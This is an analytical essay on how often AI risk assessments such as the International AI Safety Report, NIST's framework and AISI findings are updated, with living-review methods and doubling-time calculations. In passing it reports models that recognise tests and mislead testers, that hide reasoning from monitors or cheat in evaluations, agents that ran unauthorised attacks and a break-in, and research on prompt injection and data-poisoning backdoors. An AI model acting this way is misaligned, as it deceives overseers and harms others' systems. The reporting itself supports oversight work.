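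## Short updates between full editions: the International AI Safety Report

In 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* began publishing Key Updates between its full editions, rather than speeding up the editions themselves. Each Key Update is a short report on a few selected topics. Two came out that autumn, between the first and second full reports.

In the foreword to the first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Yoshua Bengio wrote that AI moves too quickly for a single yearly publication, and that significant changes can come within "months, sometimes weeks". In an article about the update, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio and the two lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, also noted that reasoning models were new in January 2025 and ordinary tools by October. They argued that people get used to each advance so quickly that they find it hard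 to judge how fast AI is improving. If so, a dated comparison with nine months earlier is useful even to readers who follow the news closely.

| Document | Published | Time since the previous one | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | None | First version, for the Seoul summit |
| First full report | January 2025 | About eight months | Capabilities, a wide range of risks, risk management |
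| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | About nine months | Capabilities, biology, cyber, AI companions, jobs, oversight |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | 41 days | Safeguards and risk management |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | 70 days | Capabilities, "emerging risks", risk management |

The updates came late and close together. Readers got nothing new for almost nine months, then both updates and the 2026 edition in under four months. If the updates had been evenly spaced between editions, the first would have appeared around the end of May. Staffing may be part of the reason. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing of both updates and the 2026 edition, and planning for that edition ran until July under two interim leads. The second update appeared only days before the evidence cut-off for the 2026 edition, so it served more to preview that edition than to update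 the previous one.

### How the team makes an update

Neither update identifies who chose the topics. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the series, so presumably he chose them, alone or with the lead writers. The first update concentrates on areas where "especially significant changes" had occurred since January 2025.

Besides Bengio, 18 people wrote the first update and 13 wrote the second. All of them also worked on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The same 23 senior advisers served for both updates. Experts from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN gave technical feedback on both updates, and a similar panel, with 29 countries, did so for the 2026 report.

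Far fewer people outside this circle reviewed each update than reviewed a full edition. The team thanks five specialists for comments on the first update and three for comments on the second, compared with about 70 for the 2026 edition, along with 18 companies and about 30 civil society groups. It isn't clear whether companies or civil society groups reviewed the updates. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) lists four Australian organisations as contributors to the update, but the update's own acknowledgements list only individuals. The same four organisations reviewed the 2026 edition, so the department may have reused its list.

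The second update has 17 pages before its references, and the 2026 edition has 156. With references, the 2026 edition runs to 220 pages, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. The January 2025 report had nearly 300, according to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). Each update still cites about 170 works, so it is a condensed review of research. An asterisk marks every reference that an AI company published, and every preprint with at least half of its authors at such companies. Readers can use the asterisks to judge, for example, the passage on the precautionary safeguards that developers adopted in 2025, which relies heavily on the companies' own documents.

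### What the first update changed

The clearest change was in software. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems of small to medium size. The best models solved almost none of them at the start of 2024, about 40% in late 2024, and over 60% by the time of the update. The update warned that some models had probably memorised parts of the test, since up to 35% of their text matched the problems word for word, compared with 18% on similar tasks from other tests. On a newer test designed to avoid this, the top reasoning model without tools solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. The rise on SWE-bench Verified is therefore stronger evidence that models improved than it is of how much they improved.

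The update also reported that the 50% time horizon on software and reasoning tasks had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year, which implies a doubling time of at most about 4.4 months (12 / log₂(120/18)). Bengio and colleagues wrote in their article that it had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, which implies nearly the same doubling time.

The October update was the first in the series to cover reasoning models fully. In January, Bengio could only add a note about OpenAI's o3 at the front of a finished report. The update explains that developers reward these models for correct answers late in training, and that the models then use more computing power to write out intermediate steps before they reply. This produced large gains without larger training runs, so a government that watches only the size of training runs could miss a big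 improvement in what models can do.

Alongside the Olympiad gold medals, the update included evidence of the new models' weaknesses. One study found that reasoning models failed at problems above a certain complexity, even with enough computing power. In another study, models' scores fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. In tests of ordinary office work, the best agents completed fewer than 40% of the tasks in a customer service simulation and 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm.

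On oversight, the update described a small number of studies in which models recognised a test and changed their behaviour, sometimes in ways that misled the testers. It stressed that most of this evidence came from laboratory conditions. Monitors may be able to catch such behaviour by reading a reasoning model's intermediate steps, but these steps don't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

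The publicity presented one finding less carefully than the update did. PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) says that models are "increasingly likely to demonstrate awareness that they are being evaluated". The update introduced the same finding as preliminary research that applied under certain circumstances. Risk assessments that use the finding should take the wording from the update.

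### What the second update added

The second Key Update to the *International AI safety report* covers what developers and governments do to reduce risk. Its main idea is defence in depth, in which developers combine several imperfect safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. They first train a model to refuse harmful requests, or remove dangerous material from its training data. They then add filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. After release, monitoring and watermarks (hidden patterns that identify AI-made content) help trace misuse. The update leaves the last layer, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to the 2026 edition.

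The evidence on individual layers was mixed. Companies reported that prompt injections, inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, were succeeding less often. Even so, attackers given ten tries still got through about half the time. If the tries were independent, the success rate of a single try, *p*, would follow from

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5

which gives a *p* of about 7%. A safeguard can thus block 93% of attempts and still fail against every second attacker who keeps trying.

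Attackers can also target a model's training data, where as few as 250 malicious documents can make the model misbehave in response to particular prompts. One safeguard can also weaken another. If developers correct a model based on its written reasoning, it may leave out the suspicious steps but still produce the harmful output.

The International AI Safety Report called protections for open-weight models "immature". Developers had tried to make such models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could restore it. Removing dangerous material from the training data beforehand seemed to work better.

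At least 12 companies had published or announced a Frontier AI Safety Framework, a plan for testing and controlling their strongest models, and over half of these plans dated from 2025. The number of plans is weak evidence of how safe the companies are. The International AI Safety Report cited a study in which companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarks and worst on protecting model weights from theft. It also found no clear method for deciding how much risk is acceptable. The EU, China and the G7 had also introduced frameworks, but too recently for anyone to judge their effects.

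*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* criticised the January report for dealing mainly with technical ways of reducing risk. The second update addresses this criticism only slightly, with eight pages on technical methods and about three on institutions.

### Whether nine months was quick enough

The first update was slow by Bengio's own standard of "months, sometimes weeks". OpenAI released o3 in April, but the reviewed account of reasoning models wasn't published until October. The time horizon roughly tripled between January and August.

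The update was also slightly out of date on the day it appeared. Its figure of "over 60%" for the best score on SWE-bench Verified was still correct, but the team noted in the press release that the best score had passed 70% since the writers finished the text.

The Key Update was far shorter than the 2026 edition, but its newest evidence wasn't much fresher at publication. Its newest dated test score is from August 2025, so it was between six and eleven weeks old when the update came out, compared with just over nine weeks for the 2026 edition. Some of the work, such as collecting comments from 30 countries, probably takes about as long for 20 pages as for 200. Key Updates help readers by coming out between full editions.

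The newest numbers were published less formally. The 70% figure was in the press release, and Bengio and colleagues gave two cyber results in their article that they had left out of the update. During 2025, leading models' success rate at writing a working exploit for a real software flaw in one attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30%. In the same study, the number of previously unknown flaws that models found rose from seven with GPT-4.1 to 22 with GPT-5. It makes sense to publish single measurements this way and save the panel's time for judgments, but someone who downloads only the update won't see them.

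### Replaced statements and missing topics

Both updates describe what has changed since January 2025, topic by topic, but don't list the sentences in the full report that no longer hold. A developer who has copied a sentence about agents into a risk assessment has to find the matching passage in the update and work out whether it contradicts the old sentence, qualifies it, or adds something unrelated.

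When an update omits a topic, readers can't tell whether the writers checked it and found nothing new or didn't check it. The first update, for example, has a section on biological weapons but none on chemical weapons. Given the rule for choosing topics, the omission suggests that less had changed on chemical weapons, but it might also mean that researchers had produced less evidence. The second update has a single theme, so readers can't infer from a topic's absence whether the earlier judgment still holds.

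Cyber attacks show how this can matter. The first update, in October, judged that AI systems were still weak at carrying out full attacks without human guidance, and that people working with AI were the main threat in the near term. In November, Anthropic published its account of the espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the tactical work. The second update came out the same month, but it covered safeguards and didn't reassess the cyber threat. The October judgment still held, because people had approved the main steps of the attacks, but readers had to work that out for themselves or wait until February.

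The longest gap concerns bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. The January 2025 report covered all of them, but neither update has a section on them, and the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The series' latest assessment of these subjects therefore still rests on evidence from 2024. A footnote in the 2026 edition discloses the narrower scope and refers readers to a UN scientific panel for broader concerns, but someone who opens only the 2025 edition won't see it. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 covers human rights and the environment, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

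Web pages can make the problem worse by showing a later date than the document they link to. The Australian department's page on the first update is dated 1 June 2026, but the update itself is from October 2025.

### What the 2026 edition did with the updates

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* absorbed much of what was in the updates. It repeated the Olympiad results and the account of reasoning models, extended the SWE-bench Verified chart to November 2025, and gave societal resilience its own section, as promised. It also made some judgments firmer. The October update had treated models' ability to recognise a test as a possibility, and the February report stated that this had become more common.

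But the introduction and the list of key developments compare everything with January 2025 and don't mention the updates. Each chapter has a passage on what is new since the last full report, which helps people who skipped the updates, but people who relied on them have to work out for themselves what has changed since then, and it is easy to get wrong.

The October update put the length of tasks that agents can complete at over two hours, while the February edition put it at about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Agents hadn't got worse between the two, because the October figure is for a 50% success rate and the February one is for tasks that agents complete "reliably", which probably means a higher rate. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced the February edition with a claim about tasks of "multiple hours".

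The count of 12 companies also changed meaning, from those known to have a safety framework in November to those that had published or updated one during 2025 in the February count. In its chapter on how developers build AI, the 2026 report still gave a doubling time of about seven months for agents' software tasks, although the figures in its first update imply 4.4 months or less. Both can be correct, because the longer estimate is an average that includes slower years, but a planner needs to know which one describes recent progress.

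None of these errors is serious, and the updates have advantages over publishing nothing between editions. An official can read 17 pages before a meeting. The writers can revise the biology section without reopening every other chapter. Because the international panel sees the text, readers in many countries can use it much as they use the full report. The panel's review may also have helped keep the caveats about memorised test answers and poor results in office work, which the press release left out.

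The format suits readers who want to know what is new, but it is much less useful to a developer checking whether a particular sentence still holds. The team could help that developer with a page that lists the full report's main judgments and marks each one "changed", "checked and unchanged" or "not checked". The list would take some time because reviewers would have to agree on every entry, but marking a judgment "not checked" would need no new research.

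### After February 2026

No Key Update to the 2026 edition appears to have come out by December 2026, and the team doesn't appear to have announced a third edition. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a page last revised on 1 June 2026, still puts the number of updates since January 2025 at two. By December, ten months after the second edition, readers had already waited longer than they did for the first update.

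The UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, wrote a short report in response to one event, whereas the Key Updates collected a year's developments on several topics. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It saved time by releasing an "advance unedited version", though it also chose a week when world leaders were meeting in New York. The brief came out a little over two months after the incident, which is quick for 40 experts from all regions but no faster than the Key Updates reported their newest test scores.

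A judgment in the February edition is less reassuring after the July incident, though the brief doesn't refute it. That edition defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and said that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". The panel found that stopping the July incident was no assurance that people can reliably keep today's agents under control. But people did stop the agents, and the panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control. The brief also uses a broader definition, which requires only that people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop a system.

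The panel's co-chairs have described its preliminary report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, and the panel's next annual report is to inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Until the *International AI Safety Report* team publishes another update, developers who start from the February edition will have to find the panel's brief themselves and work out which of that edition's judgments it affects.

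## Documents that are revised continuously or by numbered version

The publisher of a living document revises its text as evidence arrives, following a procedure it has announced beforehand. The Key Updates to the *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, left the text of the full report unchanged.

One way to keep a risk assessment current is to issue numbered versions, each replacing the last. Medical researchers go further and keep revising a single text for as long as its question stays open. AI testing institutes mostly publish separate findings instead, often about one model each, and leave readers to combine them.

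### Numbered versions

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for organisations that build or use AI. NIST called it a living document and planned to number its revisions, so that a major revision would produce version 2.0 and a minor one version 1.1. It promised a table listing the version number, date and description of every change, and expected to hold a formal review with outside input no later than 2028. It also planned to incorporate readers' comments into a companion Playbook twice a year.

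Under these rules, a developer who had relied on a passage in version 1.0 could check the table to see whether it had changed. But in August 2026, more than three and a half years after publication, the framework was still at version 1.0. NIST had put new material into separate "profiles", which apply the framework to a particular subject. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a profile on generative AI from July 2024 and a concept note from April 2026 for one on critical infrastructure. NIST published the framework two months after ChatGPT came out. Guidance on the systems most readers now have in mind is therefore in the generative AI profile, and someone who downloads only version 1.0 will miss it.

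The slow pace of revision does limited harm, because the framework is mostly about method. For example, NIST explains why risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those in real use, which is as true in 2026 as in 2023. Faster revision would also take a lot of work, since developing the framework took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations, according to NIST.

A revision is under way, and NIST mentions one instruction for it in a notice above the online copy of its *Executive Summary* (2023). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction has nothing to do with new evidence about AI. NIST's planned table would describe such a change, but NIST didn't promise to give the reason, which readers need to tell a scientific correction from a political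 one.

Version numbers make false reports of an update easier to check. AI Security Wire's *NIST Publishes AI RMF 2.0 with New Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning* announces a finished version 2.0. CallSphere's *NIST AI RMF 2.0 update* reports only a draft, from 8 April 2026, and places Washington DC in Illinois. NIST lists neither the finished version nor the draft. It did release the concept note on critical infrastructure on 7 April, and CallSphere may have mistaken this for a draft of version 2.0.

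China revises its AI Safety Governance Framework by numbered version. The framework lists kinds of AI risk and measures against them. TC260, a national standards committee on cybersecurity, issued version 1.0 in September 2024 and version 2.0 in September 2025. The first version divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from its use. The second added a group for wider knock-on effects on society, a method for grading how serious a risk is, and more on open-source models and loss of control. The new number shows readers that version 1.0 is no longer current, but they have to compare the two texts to find out which measures changed.

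A new edition can also explain what changed. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which updates GO-Science's 2023 scenarios, explains that GO-Science kept the method and most of the main uncertainties, separated the effect on jobs from the spread of AI, and entirely rewrote the evidence. Someone who tested a policy against the old scenarios can therefore keep the test's structure but not its evidence. GO-Science also chose to describe outcomes in 2030 rather than individual models, because details about models could soon be outdated.

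In the PDF of this otherwise careful edition, GO-Science titled its annex of changes "Updates since the April 2024 report", though the earlier scenarios came out in April 2025.

### Separate findings about individual models

AISI publishes far more often than NIST revises its framework. Between April and September 2026, AISI posted cyber evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, and a comparison of open and closed models. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software supplied by others. Separate posts are probably the best format available for a developer with a question about one of these models, because each post covers a particular model or test.

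The format works less well for someone who needs a judgment about the risk as a whole. On 21 July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A few weeks earlier, it had shown that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes how capable the agent looks and how fast frontier capabilities seem to advance. Both results could affect how to interpret scores AISI had already published, such as April's for Mythos Preview, because cheating can make a model look too strong and a tight limit can make it look too weak. A reader of the April post can't tell whether AISI would now raise the scores, lower them or leave them unchanged.

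On 26 October, AISI published two posts on biology. In one, it found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models is an effective safeguard, though not necessarily a durable one if someone fine-tunes the model. In the other, it tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, some attackers won't need the filtered model, so the value of the safeguard depends partly on the result of that test.

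Gains at separate steps of an attack also multiply. Suppose an attack has three independent steps, and three studies each find that AI makes a different step 1.6 times as likely to succeed. The whole attack is then about four times as likely to succeed, but that figure won't be published unless someone combines the studies.

AISI combined two years of results in its trends report of December 2025. AISI had not published a second edition by late October 2026, but its short letter to Burnham in November gave an overall judgment.

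A series of findings can also stop without anyone marking it as finished. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the US testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing models internally. A reader could easily mistake its last solo assessments for its current view, which may have changed since.

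Publications since June have been piecemeal. A joint assessment by the two institutes appeared on AISI's website in July and found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models on cyber. In October, Scale AI published a chemistry test developed with the US centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test contains 600 questions with possible dangerous uses, and the roughly 30 models that Scale tested generally answered half correctly, with the best at about 67%.

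The centre, now called CAISSI, still issues guidance on testing methods. In November, it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Such guidance can help others run good tests, but it does not include the results of the centre's own.

Other official findings appear in companies' documents. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the US centre found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A developer who wants to know what governments have learned about the newest models therefore also has to read its competitors' system cards.

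### How living reviews work in medicine

In a systematic review, researchers collect all the studies on one question by a fixed method and judge what they show together. In a living systematic review, they go on doing this after publication. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. The researchers write a protocol before they start. It fixes the question: which patients, which treatment, compared with what, and which outcomes count.
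2. They repeat the same search of the same databases on a schedule, often every month.
3. Two people independently check each new study against the inclusion criteria. For example, they may accept only trials that assigned patients to treatments at random.
4. They judge how likely each study is to be biased, and add its data to the analysis.
5. If the result crosses a threshold for changing the conclusion, they rewrite the review and send it to peer reviewers. Otherwise they record the date of the search and say that the conclusion stands.
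6. They keep every version available, with a note of what is new.

When a topic was missing from the Key Updates, readers couldn't tell whether it hadn't changed or nobody had checked it. The record in step 5 solves this problem.

A threshold matters because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a treatment does nothing and researchers test for an effect at the usual 5% level each time new data arrive, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five equally spaced tests and 19% after ten. Some teams therefore require stronger evidence for early changes.

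In 2017, the medical researcher Julian Elliott and colleagues proposed three conditions for updating a review continuously: the question matters to a decision, the current evidence leaves important uncertainty, and new studies are likely to change the answer. When one of these no longer applies, the team can stop updating the review and leave a dated final version.

Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews, followed this approach during the pandemic. In May 2020, it published a living review on treating COVID-19 with blood plasma from people who had recovered. The first version covered eight small studies with 32 patients in total, and the reviewers could say almost nothing about whether the treatment worked. A year later, after several large trials, they concluded with high certainty that plasma doesn't reduce deaths among patients with moderate to severe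 disease. Doctors could follow the change from one version to the next without piecing together the trials themselves.

### What carries over to AI

| Part of a living review | Use in an AI assessment |
|---|---|
| Protocol | Works if the question is about a step in a threat model, since a question about one model soon loses its interest |
| Scheduled search | Works, but has to include system cards and institutes' posts, because much of the evidence never reaches a journal |
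| Inclusion criteria | Need to cover the model version, safeguards, tools and computing limits |
| Average across studies | Doesn't work across model generations |
| Threshold for a new conclusion | Works, for example when a model first beats the expert baseline |
| Version history | Works unchanged |
| Stopping rule | Works, though a new kind of model may reopen the question |

Averaging fails because a drug stays the same from trial to trial, whereas a developer may replace an AI model before the results are out. Medical reviewers often combine ratios with this formula, where SE is the standard error, so that more precise trials count for more:

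ln(pooled ratio) = Σ *w*ᵢ ln(ratioᵢ) / Σ *w*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ = 1/SEᵢ²

In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, novices with AI succeeded 0.79 times as often as those without it, with a standard error of about 0.61 on the log scale. Suppose a second trial, using models from late 2026, found a ratio of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.4. The formula would give a pooled ratio of about 1.5, which describes neither the 2025 models nor the 2026 models. A developer who used it for a new model would probably underestimate the risk.

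Assessors could list results by the model's release date and base their judgment on the strongest models people can get. They should also treat successes and failures differently. Once a model that anyone can download has written a working exploit, attackers will keep that ability whatever comes out next. But even if every model so far has failed a test, the next release may pass it, so assessors should name the tested models in every negative finding and mark the finding as unverified when a clearly stronger model appears.

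Elliott's three conditions apply well to AI risk assessments. The question of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory meets all three, because developers choose safeguards partly based on the answer, the evidence is imprecise, and today's models are better than those in the trial. Evidence has settled the question of whether agents can correct any of their own mistakes in software, so it no longer meets all three. An assessment could leave that judgment unchanged and date it.

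The UK government revises a much larger set of judgments in its National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified. The National Risk Register is the public version. For each risk, the responsible department describes a reasonable worst case, and officials score its likelihood and impact on five-point scales with help from outside experts. They used to redo the whole assessment about every two years. By January 2025, when the government published a new register, it had moved to a more continuous process in which officials can revise individual risks as the evidence changes.

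An AI baseline could divide the work the same way, with one team responsible for the cyber entry and another for biology. The public register is a weaker example to follow. Its previous edition came out in August 2023, and for the next 17 months outsiders saw only those scores, even if officials had revised the classified ones. Officials also judge the likelihood of malicious risks over two years, a period in which AI companies release several generations of models.

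### The April 2025 date stamp

The three UK government papers of October 2023 had no version rules, and their dates are now misleading. Each is marked "Updated 28 April 2025" near the top, but Annex B still forecasts what will happen "by 2025" and "over the next 18 months", and the discussion paper still describes AI agents "as of late 2023".

The revision almost certainly didn't change the papers themselves, since the UK government logged only the addition of Annex C. The opening of the online text also matches the PDF of *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (UK Government, 2023), which has "October 2023" on its cover. The government's website probably gives every document listed on a landing page the date of that page's latest change. Even Annex C dates from 2023, and GO-Science warned in it that some aspects might soon become dated.

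The landing page gives 25 October 2023 as the publication date, so the 18-month forecast in Annex B expired on 25 April 2025, three days before the new stamp. A reader who trusted the stamp would think the forecast ran until October 2026.

One newsletter took the stamp at face value. Pascal's *The Safety and Security Risks of Generative AI to 2025* calls Annex B the UK government's "April 2025 report" and presents threats that officials expected by 2025 as still to come. Pascal credits the text to ChatGPT-4o, so the model apparently made the mistake and Pascal didn't notice it. The mistake is easy to make, but one case doesn't show how common it is.

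A line under each title would keep readers from mistaking an addition to the collection for a revision of the text: "Text unchanged since October 2023. Annex C added to this collection in April 2025." It would be better still to give both the date the text last changed and the date someone last checked it against new evidence.

The UK government marked the *International AI Safety Report 2025* more clearly. Its old page has a notice that the publication "was withdrawn" and that the report and its updates have moved to their own website. Few people will mistake that page for the current version. But "withdrawn" is a poor choice of word, because scientists may think that the authors retracted their findings.

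### Objections to constant revision

Testing institutes have few staff to spare for continuous revision, but they can limit it to the judgments that meet Elliott's conditions. Suppose ten of an assessment's 40 main judgments meet them, and a specialist needs half a day a month to check each one. The checking would take five working days a month, about a quarter of a full-time job. Even if it took four times as long, one full-time specialist could do it. Rewriting a judgment takes longer, but is necessary only when the evidence crosses the threshold. The institutes also pay for the testing, which is the most expensive part, whether or not anyone combines the results.

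A text that keeps changing is hard to cite, because the sentence a developer relied on may be gone when a regulator looks for it. Official terms in the United States have also changed. A recent executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The US testing centre has had three names since 2024, so a search for one name can miss what it published under the others.

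Publishers can make each version of a document easier to cite by giving it a permanent address and a unique number. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft guide to attacks on AI systems, numbered SP 2400-102e2026. The number includes the year of the edition, so even a footnote shows it. A developer can cite a continuously revised document with such numbers more precisely than the UK's supposedly fixed papers of 2023.

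Frequent edits also give officials more chances to change a text without review or under pressure, and recent events in the United States make this a serious worry. Hindustan Times reports that White House officials had CAISI remove an announcement about its work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. Transformer adds that the Commerce Department gave no explanation. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that officials have since asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, and that critics fear the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry.

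A public log of revisions can help if it records what changed, why, and who reviewed it. One reviewer could approve a corrected test score, while a change to a judgment could require review by outside experts. A government could still order an edit, but the edit will be visible if earlier versions are public and other people keep copies. Fixed reports offer no better protection, since officials can stop publishing them, as they did with CAISI's assessments.

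The *International AI Safety Report* does not need approval from the 30 countries on its panel, a requirement that would be unworkable with monthly updates. For a continuously updated version, the panel could comment once on the update procedure and see the text again only when a judgment changes.

Governments could agree in advance, for example, that a well-run laboratory trial with an interval entirely above 1 would change the judgment on novice uplift from "unclear" to "likely". When such a trial appeared, the writers would only have to check that it qualified. Governments should find it easier to accept a rule before they know which result it will produce. A government that disliked the outcome could still argue that the trial failed the criteria, but that dispute would be much narrower than one about the whole report.

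## How often a reference baseline would need updating

A baseline is too old once relying on it would lead someone to a different decision than current evidence would. For example, a developer in mid-2026 that relied on the UK government's 2023 judgment that agents "struggle to perform most tasks" might see little reason to test whether its new model can run a long cyberattack by itself. But by then, Claude Mythos Preview had already completed one in AISI's simulated network.

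An old baseline can also make a barrier look lower than it is. A developer still using AISI's December 2025 trends report in March 2026 would have known about the large gain in novices' written protocols, but not about the null result from the laboratory trial published in February. The developer might have assumed that a lack of practical skill no longer held attackers back. A regulator who made the same mistake could put too much effort into chatbot filters and too little into controls on equipment and materials.

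Constantly updating the baseline causes a different error. If each of ten releases makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the last, each looks almost harmless compared with the previous one, but together they raise the success rate to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) guards against this in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even if its own models add little to what other developers already offer. A baseline therefore needs both a fixed starting point and a current comparison, and only the comparison has to change often.

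### The interval between editions

Let *L* be the delay from evidence cut-off to publication, *T* the interval between editions and *D* the doubling time, all in months. On publication day, the newest evidence is *L* months old. It keeps ageing until the next edition replaces it *T* months later, so at its oldest it is *L* + *T* months old. By then, the measured capability has grown by a factor of

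growth = 2^((*L* + *T*)/*D*)

If readers can tolerate growth up to a factor *k*, then (*L* + *T*)/*D* can't exceed log₂(*k*), which gives

*T* ≤ *D* × log₂(*k*) − *L*

The table assumes a two-month delay, roughly that of the international reports. With *k* = 2, readers accept that the best models may handle tasks up to twice as long as those in the baseline. The last column shows how much the horizon grows if a new edition comes out once a year.

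| Doubling time | What it measures | Longest interval, *k* = 2 | Longest interval, *k* = 4 | Growth with yearly editions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI's cyber tasks, as estimated in November 2025 | 6 months | 14 months | 3.4 times |
| 196 days | METR's 50% horizon on software since 2019 | 4.4 months | 10.9 months | 4.5 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI's 80% horizon on cyber tasks since late 2024, as estimated in February 2026 | 2.7 months | 7.4 months | 7.9 times |
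| 131 days | METR's 50% horizon since 2023 | 2.3 months | 6.6 months | 9.5 times |
| 4 months | METR's 80% horizon since late 2024, as calculated by AISI | 2 months | 6 months | 11 times |
| 89 days | METR's 50% horizon since 2024 | 0.9 months | 3.8 months | 28 times |

We can compare the last column with what happened. Until February 2026, readers of the first *International AI safety report* had to rely on evidence from December 2024, a gap that is also about 14 months. Bengio and colleagues put the 50% horizon at about 40 minutes in January 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which is 18 times as long. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the low end would be about eight times the January 2025 figure.

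The delay matters more as progress speeds up. Cutting *L* from two months to one adds one month to *T*, the permitted interval, whatever the doubling time. That extra month makes little difference when the doubling time is eight months, but it doubles *T* when the doubling time is 89 days. If the doubling time fell to two months, a document with a two-month delay would reach *k* = 2 on the day it came out, and no update schedule could keep it within the limit.

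### How far to trust the doubling times

METR (2026) estimated all three of its doubling times in the table when it moved to a larger set of tasks. The one for the period since 2023 has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, so the permitted interval for *k* = 2 could be from 1.5 to 3.3 months. METR gave no confidence interval for the 89-day estimate, which covers the shortest period, and its later correction to recent horizons would lengthen that estimate a little. AISI's four-month figure includes Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon is at the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Without that model, the figure is 4.2 months.

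ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long would double every model's horizon, leaving the doubling time unchanged. But if METR had timed stronger professionals on the harder tasks, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would underestimate growth. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

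A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes barely differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this easier range in 2024, which may partly explain the 89-day doubling time. But growth seems to have stayed fast above that range. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes), the horizon doubled about every 3.7 months, though this is a rough figure based on only two models.

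Progress on real work may be much slower than benchmarks suggest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer. He reports that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's data predict. He uses little data from Anthropic, which he says has released less detail.

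METR found evidence of faster progress at Anthropic, whose internal data it examined from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam and METR may both be right, because they measured different kinds of work at different companies.

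If time horizons sped up as much as Anthropic's index, a doubling time of 4.7 months would fall to about 2.5 months, and the permitted interval for *k* = 2 would be two weeks. The index doesn't measure time horizons, so this only illustrates how sensitive the interval is to the doubling time.

Time horizons could also stop growing. METR says it has seen no evidence of a slowdown, but it points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so current data can't show whether a plateau is coming. One missed doubling wouldn't prove that growth had stopped, since the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times METR's estimate. During a plateau, frequent checks would waste some staff time, but officials could keep the text and add a new date. Switching to yearly editions in expectation of a plateau that never came would leave readers much worse off.

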